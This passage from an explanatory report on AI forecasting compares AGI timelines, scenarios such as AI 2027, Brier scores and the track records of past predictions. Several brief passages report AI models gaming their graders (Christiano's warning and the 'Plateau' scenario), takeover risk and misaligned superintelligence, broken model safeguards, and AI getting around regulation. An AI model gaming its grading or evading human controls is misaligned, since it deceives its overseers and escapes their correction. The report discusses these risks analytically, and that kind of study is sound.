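Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is closer to Kokotajlo on the feedback loop. Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (November 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. His warning concerns losing control of very capable AI, which could happen before most firms had adopted agents.

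### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Researchers who publish on AI know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues kept their survey invitation vague so that strong views on AI's future would not affect who replied, and offered $50. They checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found no large effect. People who choose a career in AI may still be more optimistic about it than other scientists.

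More than a third of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's second wave worked at policy think tanks, and fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. That mix probably helps them with questions about adoption. The superforecasters earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks even more than domain experts did. Metaculus users choose whether to join, and people who follow technology closely are probably more likely to do so.

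The named forecasters have more obvious interests. Erdil works for a company that sells AI. Patel has an audience and sponsors to keep. The AI Futures Project publishes proposals for slowing AI development, and an early date makes these seem more urgent. But its members have moved their dates in both directions and published an unflattering check of their own scenario, which counts in their favour.

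Company leaders have the most at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often the biggest investors, so their spending isn't independent evidence for their forecasts.

### Disagreements over definitions, capability, diffusion and feedback

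These forecasts concern different events, as the table shows.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | About 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
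| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because people answered different questions at different times. An AI that can replace AI researchers may be unable to do a surgeon's job, so a forecast of 2027 for replacing AI researchers does not contradict one of 2040 for replacing surgeons. But Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different odds for the same event in the same conversation, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

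**Capability.** Sarma and colleagues ask whether larger versions of today's methods will be enough for AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks not, because language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. He said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Patel also thinks that today's models lack important abilities, yet expects superintelligence by 2030, reasoning that automated researchers would find what is missing. The main disagreement is over whether AI can invent methods to fix its own weaknesses. One sceptical view is that it can't, and that people will have to invent them.

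Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both sides expect these models to score higher on familiar tests, so higher scores would do little to settle the disagreement. Whether the models can handle unfamiliar problems that take many steps would be stronger evidence.

**Diffusion.** Sarma and colleagues use "economic skeptics" for people who doubt that even AGI would change the economy quickly. The dispute is hard to settle as data comes in, because fast take-up with flat productivity is consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve, in which productivity stalls or dips before it rises.

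None of the dates in the table is for adoption. The people who have thought hardest about when AI will become very capable may have no special insight into when a hospital will use it. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that such forecasters have a much weaker record on politics and the economy than on capability. Government action could also make a technical forecast wrong. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. In the ninth survey wave, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

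Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most over how far AI can speed up its own development. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were also split over the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent gave about even odds that the argument is broadly right, the same answer as in 2016.

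Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the share of AI research that AI does. By Anthropic's measure, which Patel cites, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But a rising share does not prove that progress is accelerating, since companies may need the extra labour just to maintain the old pace.

### What a scenario is for

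A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and its details make it unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will happen. Vivid details can make the scenario feel more likely, which is a good reason not to read it as a forecast.

Scenarios are useful for testing plans. Sarma and colleagues compare them with military planning, where officers prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. City officials who plan to retrain office workers over 15 years can ask whether the plan would still work if agents took over most office work in five. Scenario writers also have to say what must happen first, which gives readers something to watch for.

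*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario. It begins with unreliable agents and ends, by the end of 2027, with a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests. AI first takes over programming and then speeds up AI research, and it goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The scenario therefore assumes that current methods are good enough to automate research, and that the resulting speedup more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

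Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, also measure actual progress against it. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by early 2026 progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. This is compatible with being five months ahead in November, because the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up research.

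The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research produces rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build advanced AI.

In the slow scenario, "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality data, and artificial data is a costly and poor substitute. Agents learn from programs that score their work, but they often learn to trick these programs, and skills in one field don't carry over to others. Fitting AI into complicated business processes takes years. Investors lose patience, and by late 2026 progress has slowed sharply.

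In the scenario, the leading company makes a last attempt in 2027, with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, the result is disappointing and AI stocks crash, but cheap, modest AI tools keep spreading and are an ordinary part of life by 2029. In the other, the attempt produces a much more reliable agent. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, a research group breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks.

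Even in "Plateau", coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026. Slower progress in capability would therefore not stop adoption, since firms would still have years of work to do with the agents they already had.

In CFG's "Big AI" scenario, agents can carry out long workflows and transform industries, but they make enough mistakes that people still have to supervise them. Access to computing power determines who can build the best models, and a few companies come to dominate. The table lists observations that would help distinguish the three scenarios.

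| What to watch | *AI 2027* | "Big AI" | "Plateau" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speed-up | Keeps rising quickly | Useful, with people still needed | Fades as progress slows |
| Long tasks without supervision | Agents soon need no help | Agents finish most, people check | Agents lose track and make basic errors |
| Skills outside checkable work | Spread quickly | Good enough for many industries | Stay narrow |
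| Money for larger models | Keeps flowing | Goes to a few dominant firms | Dries up |

The evidence at the end of 2026 does not fit any one column. "Plateau" is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements, which show no general slowdown, and with Anthropic's spending on computing, which has been growing fourfold a year. But the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work hardly moved between March and October, as one would expect if agents still lost track during long tasks. Anthropic's doubled pace fits *AI 2027* best, though it would also fit "Big AI" if the pace rose no further. Data on research speed-up over the next year or two should therefore be more informative than another record on a programming test.

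Neither of CFG's two main variables is the speed of adoption. In "Plateau", capability and adoption both advance slowly. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect capability to improve quickly while institutions hold back its effects. An observer would have to compare what agents can do with how much work firms give them to recognise that future.

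## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI for 2027 or 2050, but people have been making predictions about AI for decades, and the dates for many of these have passed. In recent years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, although most of the famous failed predictions were too optimistic about AI.

### How to score a probability

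A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

over all the questions. Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose two forecasters answer the same four questions.

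| Did the event happen? | Cautious forecaster | Penalty | Bold forecaster | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.125 | | 0.164 |

The bold forecaster was closer on three questions out of four but has the worse score, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, such as saying 70% when they think an event has a 70% chance.

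*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Metaculus users had an average Brier score of 0.146 (lower is better) on the questions that had resolved in a tournament on AI research that began in December 2018. Someone who put 62% on the right answer every time would score about the same. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the same figure for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters in other tournaments, and 0.195 for those of regular participants. But scores from different tournaments are hard to compare, because some questions are much easier than others. A forecaster who knows little can score 0.0004 by giving a 2% chance to each of a hundred events, none of which happens.

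### Benchmarks and time horizons

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict scores on AI benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month.

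Accounts differ on whose forecasts were worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and that the superforecasters were the furthest off, with forecasts that were still too low in the second year.

A larger tournament supports Sarma and colleagues. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about global threats, and 38 of the questions have now resolved. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

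| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' difficulty was with AI in particular.

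Later forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and other people's. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

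Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 came closer. In January, Cotra's median prediction for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, this looked far too low to Cotra. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

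METR reportedly found in November that the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. This is at the upper edge of the January range, 0.7 doublings above the January median and at least 1.3 doublings below the March guess. The January forecast was therefore too low, but the March correction seems to have been too high by a larger margin. This conclusion is provisional because Cotra had doubted that METR could measure such long horizons.

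The score depends heavily on the exact figure. Cotra's range implies a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64 if METR settled on 41 hours and 0.04 if it settled on 39. METR's measurements are not nearly that precise. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

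The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did worse on the 80% horizon. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all three to four hours for the end of the year. According to Todd, a model had reached three hours by April, when the survey opened.

### Odds on the 2026 proofs

Several groups had estimated the odds of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's medians alongside those of Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title. The Metaculus forecast comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), and the other two forecasts come from Todd.

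| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
| Metaculus (17 forecasters) | Median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 |
| Panel of experts and superforecasters, 2025 | About 20% by 2030 |
| Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected that proof in 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's agents had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts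 that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each settled a well-known open problem.

People had mostly put low odds on such proofs. One success doesn't refute a 20% chance by 2030, since one in five events given those odds should happen. The survey's median is harder to defend, because it was 28 years too late even though respondents were asked less than two years before the answer came.

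Mayland's 2% forecast will probably still score almost perfectly. He noticed that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so no proof from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. If the question resolves as "no", Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004, where 0 is perfect, and Todd's 7%, which Todd calls "woefully off", will score 0.005.

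The institute is applying its rules strictly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that it has called the proof historic but will not pay until mathematicians understand it. That could take a while, since Häggström puts the AI's explanation at more than 250,000 pages. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek the Navier–Stokes prize. A forecaster's score may therefore reflect knowledge of the prize rules rather than foresight about the mathematics, which matters to anyone using these scores to choose whom to trust.

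Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, came closest. Early in 2025, he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That implied mid-2026, which was about two months too early, and a competitor solved one before DeepMind did. Mayland says he mainly had to decide how seriously to take Hassabis.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025 because companies were expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. On that path, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than on the fast path. Greenblatt had not considered the fast path the most likely outcome, so the miss counts only slightly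 against him.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They couldn't in 1985, and they still can't do all of it in 2026.

In 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton had based advice about a whole profession on a forecast about reading images. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Even if AI had matched radiologists on every scan in 2021, that would not have been enough reason to stop training them.

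The bet on self-driving cars is a better test because its terms were exact. In November 2010, the journalist Ryan Avent thought that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) wagered $500 that on her 16th birthday a person without a licence would still be unable to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it. Lee reported in April 2026 that he had won the bet, which had come due in March.

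Lee had given several reasons in 2010. A lab prototype takes longer than people expect to become a product, and a car has to be far safer than a phone because its failures kill people. A manufacturer would face larger lawsuits than an ordinary driver, and regulators would fear being blamed for a new kind of death. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problems, but not both, because the legal debate would only seriously begin once the cars had a good safety record.

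Avent was partly right. By 2026, people in several American cities could hail a taxi with no driver. Lee himself had expected software to match human drivers sometime in the 2020s. An early commenter on the bet guessed that the route between the two cities might decide it. Avent would have won if the terms had required only a driverless ride across some American city.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Alexander later explained that their team had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They should therefore expect events to happen later than in their scenario more often than earlier. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened.

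| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue running at $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast in the first row clearly overestimated how well AI would score on a benchmark. The best score was 72% at the time, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the expected one. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey made a similar mistake, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

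The overall grade of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each one equally gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central path from the forecast's model.

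The scenario's description of agents in use has held up well. In the scenario, companies advertised agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but few people used them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, demonstrated it booking a trip, and struggled to find users for it. The scenario also described coding agents that were beginning to change programmers' work but still bungled tasks, the best of them costing hundreds of dollars a month. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge this broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also expected developers to instruct agents through office chat programs such as Slack, but found little sign of this.

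The forecasters graded their own predictions, some of which were vague enough to pass easily. One reader objected that the scenario had companies "frequently" updating their models but didn't define "frequently".

In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But they seem to have become too cautious about their central subject, how much AI would speed up AI research. Even the most aggressive of their August models gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November, less than three months away. They later inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that a speedup of that size had happened by then. If that inference is right, the forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

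Some predictions for 2026 are due this month. On a central path in the scenario, agents would by the end of the year succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about three working weeks. That looks too fast, because METR's latest results are about one week at the easier standard of 50% success. The scenario also had China bringing its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

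Nardo finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was nearly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted that AI propaganda would surge and that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. The accuracy of its technical predictions is still an achievement, because five years is a long time in AI.

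### Do forecasters underrate capability and overrate uptake?

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities on most benchmarks since 2021, though not on SWE-bench Verified. Their record on adoption is mixed, although people often say they overestimate it.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American work assisted by AI, end of 2025 (expert panel) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
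| Revenue of the largest AI company at an annual rate, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 (experts and superforecasters) | $3.50 to $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 (experts and superforecasters) | 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In the first three rows, which come from Todd, forecasters expected too little use or spending. The last two rows, from the 2022 tournament, are not about AI, but in them forecasters overestimated technologies that companies have to build in the physical world. Forecasts for self-driving cars and the replacement of radiologists were also too high, and the expectation in McKinsey's 2025 survey was that AI would shrink many more workforces than it did.

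A customer can buy more of an AI service in minutes, while replacing a profession or building a plant requires permits, money and other people's agreement. This difference probably predicts whether a forecast will be too high or too low better than a general rule about uptake does. Forecasts for agents could be wrong in either direction, depending on the industry.

Driverless taxis will provide another test of forecasts. They carried 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the expert panel's median forecast for 2027 is 7.3%. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, and expects each city's regulators to slow the growth.

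The futurist Roy Amara is remembered for saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Hinton's five-year forecast fits the first part, and the surveyed researchers' forecast of 2054 fits the second. But Simon overestimated what machines would do over twenty years, and the tournament forecasters underestimated what machines would do in one to three. Amara's saying also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so a believer can say in 2026 that people overestimated self-driving cars and, if everyone rides in them by 2045, say then that people underestimated them. The saying is a reasonable warning against judging a technology by its first few years, but no one can derive a number for 2036 from it.

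### From one year to ten

How good the record looks also depends on which forecasts people remember. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and counts one hit among the five settled so far. The misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The annual State of AI Report grades every prediction it makes for the coming year, and 33 of its 69 predictions have been full hits. Neither figure measures calibration, because a 48% hit rate is poor for safe predictions and very good for bold ones.

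Todd judges company leaders more favorably, finding that their claims about the next six months mostly came true within six to 18 months. But he was looking at a period of unusually fast progress, and a similar check in 1985 would have made Simon's critics look like the best forecasters.

Successes attract attention too. If a hundred people each wrote a scenario with five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, about three of the scenarios would come true in full by luck, and readers would remember those three. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay got too many specific technical predictions right for luck to be a likely explanation, but one essay is a small sample.

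Grading a forecast too early can also mislead. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sketched a scenario in which AI revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated this "meaningfully behind", based on figures from spring 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate.

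Very few forecasts of ten years or more have resolved. Simon's and Avent's forecasts and Hinton's outer limit of ten years all expected too much, but people retell these cases because they failed. None came with a probability, and an even-money bet shows only that each side thought itself more likely to win.

It is unclear whether people who forecast well over a year or two also do so over ten. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagree about the long run as much as everyone else does, so their short-term scores can't be used to decide whom to believe about it. The finding doesn't show that they will be wrong.

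Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Expertise has therefore added little to extrapolating the trend over a few years, though extrapolation is much less useful over ten years, as the extensions of METR's trend to 2036 showed.

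Errors can also compound from year to year. The horizon METR reported in November was about 1.7 times Cotra's January median. Ten yearly errors of that size would put the final figure off by a factor of about 165 if they were all in the same direction, and typically by about five if their directions were random. Someone who forecasts every year can notice a consistent bias and correct it, as Todd did by the end of 2025, but someone who makes a single forecast for 2036 can't.

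The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

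## Arguments about the size of the change and the limits of prediction

So few ten-year forecasts have resolved that track records cannot show whether AI agents will bring more change in the next decade than AI brought in the last. A forecaster needs an argument about causes. The usual argument for a larger change has three premises:

1. People and firms use existing agents far less than they could, so the spread of these agents would bring a large change even if they stopped improving.
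2. Agents are still improving.
3. More money and labour go into building and running them every year.

How strong the premises must be depends on how the change is measured. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's broad question, rose from almost nothing to 24.6% over the last decade. To rise by more in the next decade, it would have to pass about 49%. That is far from certain, since the S-curve fitted to the same data levelled off at about 40%.

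The next decade's change could much more easily exceed the last decade's in the share of work that agents do. If agents do 2% of all work now and did practically none in 2016, the next decade's increase will be larger once their share passes 4%. Economic output is similar, because AI has hardly shown up in productivity statistics so far. On these two measures, the serious dispute is about how much larger the change will be.

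### Unused capability

OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them the "capability overhang". OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* measures it by comparing typical users with power users who pay for the same subscription. Osborne (2026) warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse if they don't close the gap. Osborne runs OpenAI's programme for countries, and OpenAI earns more when people use its models more.

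The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), interprets the same gap differently. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI has not yet made something most people want to use often.

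Training should raise people's use of agents a lot if they lack skill or habit, but it should make little difference if agents are of little help in most jobs. The rapid uptake among OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, which depended partly on training sessions, supports the first explanation, but those teams can use agents without limit. A programmer's heavy use is also weak evidence of what a nurse could delegate.

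The first premise is therefore probably true of much office work and unproven elsewhere. Even where it is true, wider use of today's agents would mostly mean more work done under human supervision, because agents at OpenAI still fail most half-day tasks when nobody helps them.

### Rising capability and the easy gains

METR's measurements support the second premise, at least for tasks that a program can check. The main objection, that easy gains come first, applies to both adoption and research.

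A firm will usually start by giving agents the work that suits them best. Suppose the first tenth of its work costs 50% less when agents do it, and the next tenth costs 30% less. Delegating the first tenth saves 5% of the firm's costs and delegating the second saves 3%, so doubling the delegated work raises the savings by only 60%. This assumes that the agents stay the same. If they become reliable enough that nobody needs to check them, the savings on the first tenth will grow too.

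Whether research progress slows as ideas get harder to find depends on the parameter r, which nobody has measured precisely enough to settle the question. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay by Steve Newman, looks at AI progress over 50 years. In 1975, the most advanced AI included medical diagnosis programs that showed some skill but that no doctor used in practice. In 2000, speech recognition was just becoming practical. By 2025, AI was passing elite human performance in mathematics and programming contests. Newman finds it hard to believe that another 50 years would not produce AI far beyond today's. He also notes that the techniques for making computer chips faster reached their limits many times, and the industry kept finding new ones.

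One reader replied that much of this describes effort and test scores rather than practical results. The steps are also 25 years long, so they support a forecast for 2075 much better than one for 2036. Newman himself expects AI to become more adaptable than people in "a matter of decades" and considers predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic.

### Whether the spending can last

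The third premise is well supported for the next two years. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on hardware built from 2025 to 2027. They calculate how many AI chips can be made from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. If these agents used today's most capable models and ran continuously, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

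A week has 168 hours, so an agent that runs nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks. The range therefore corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. Some of those hours may produce nothing useful, since an agent can spend hours on a task and fail.

Li and Bye warn that the supply of agents may exceed demand. They calculate that if just a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

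A commenter on their article objects that prices will not stay at current levels. Roodman estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 47% a quarter. At that rate, the same work would cost about a twenty-fourth as much after five quarters, and AI companies would have to sell about 24 times as much of it to earn the same revenue.

Newman accepts that investment could collapse, but compares this to the dot-com crash, which was only a minor setback for the web. The comparison is fairly convincing for adoption, because idle chips would make agents cheaper for firms to use. It is less convincing for capability, which has depended on training budgets that grow every year.

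Those budgets can't keep growing at this rate until 2036. If Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled every year for five more years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $41 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If spending levelled off, the chips could still run an enormous number of agents, but developers would lose one of the main causes of recent progress. AI might by then be doing enough research to make up for that loss.

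### From more agents to more growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are "extremely bullish on AI" but consider growth above 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Growth would have to rise from about 2% a year now to 4.7% to make people twice as rich by then, and to 16.6% to make them ten times as rich. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, and they call even that "massive".

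Moll and Imas list five things that would all have to happen for growth to reach double digits. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Consumers would have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on things that still need people or scarce materials. Firms would have to invest, and someone would have to buy the extra output. Cyberattacks that use AI would have to destroy little of the value. AI would have to automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively.

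Multiplying the chances of the five conditions gives too low a figure, because the conditions are not independent. If each had an 80% chance, multiplying would give a 33% chance of all five, but an AI that automated research would also be more likely to automate other work. Someone could also lower the result by splitting one condition into two. The list is more useful for identifying where a growth forecast could fail than for calculating the probability that it is right.

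Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economy changes when agents pass thresholds in how well they coordinate, and that tests of single agents miss these thresholds. Newman uses an epidemic to show how much a threshold can matter. After 20 rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases shrink to about 120 if each infected person infects 0.9 others, but grow to about 6,700 if each infects 1.1. A similar threshold for agents would make a very large change more plausible. It would also make the date of that change harder to predict, because agents just below and just above the threshold would perform similarly on a test.

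Newman thinks that regulation, job losses and politics will slow AI only "for a while", because sufficiently advanced AI will find ways around them. In his illustration, 10,000 robots land in 2055 on the dwarf planet Ceres, where there are no permits or jobs to slow them. They build copies of themselves, reaching 10 million by 2065 and ten trillion by 2075. But this all happens after 2036, and "for a while" could easily last ten years.

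### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Some critics reject all such forecasts, whether of large or small change. The best-known philosophical argument comes from Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, a 1957 book against Marxism and other theories meant to predict where history is going. In the preface, which naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

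Popper supports the second step by pointing out that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would already have been part of human knowledge then.

This argument applies to agents because how widely people use them in 2036 will depend partly on methods that nobody has invented yet. But Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* describes the common reply that people can foresee a discovery in outline without knowing its details. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Demis Hassabis similarly expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem at about the right time, although nobody could have written the proof in advance.

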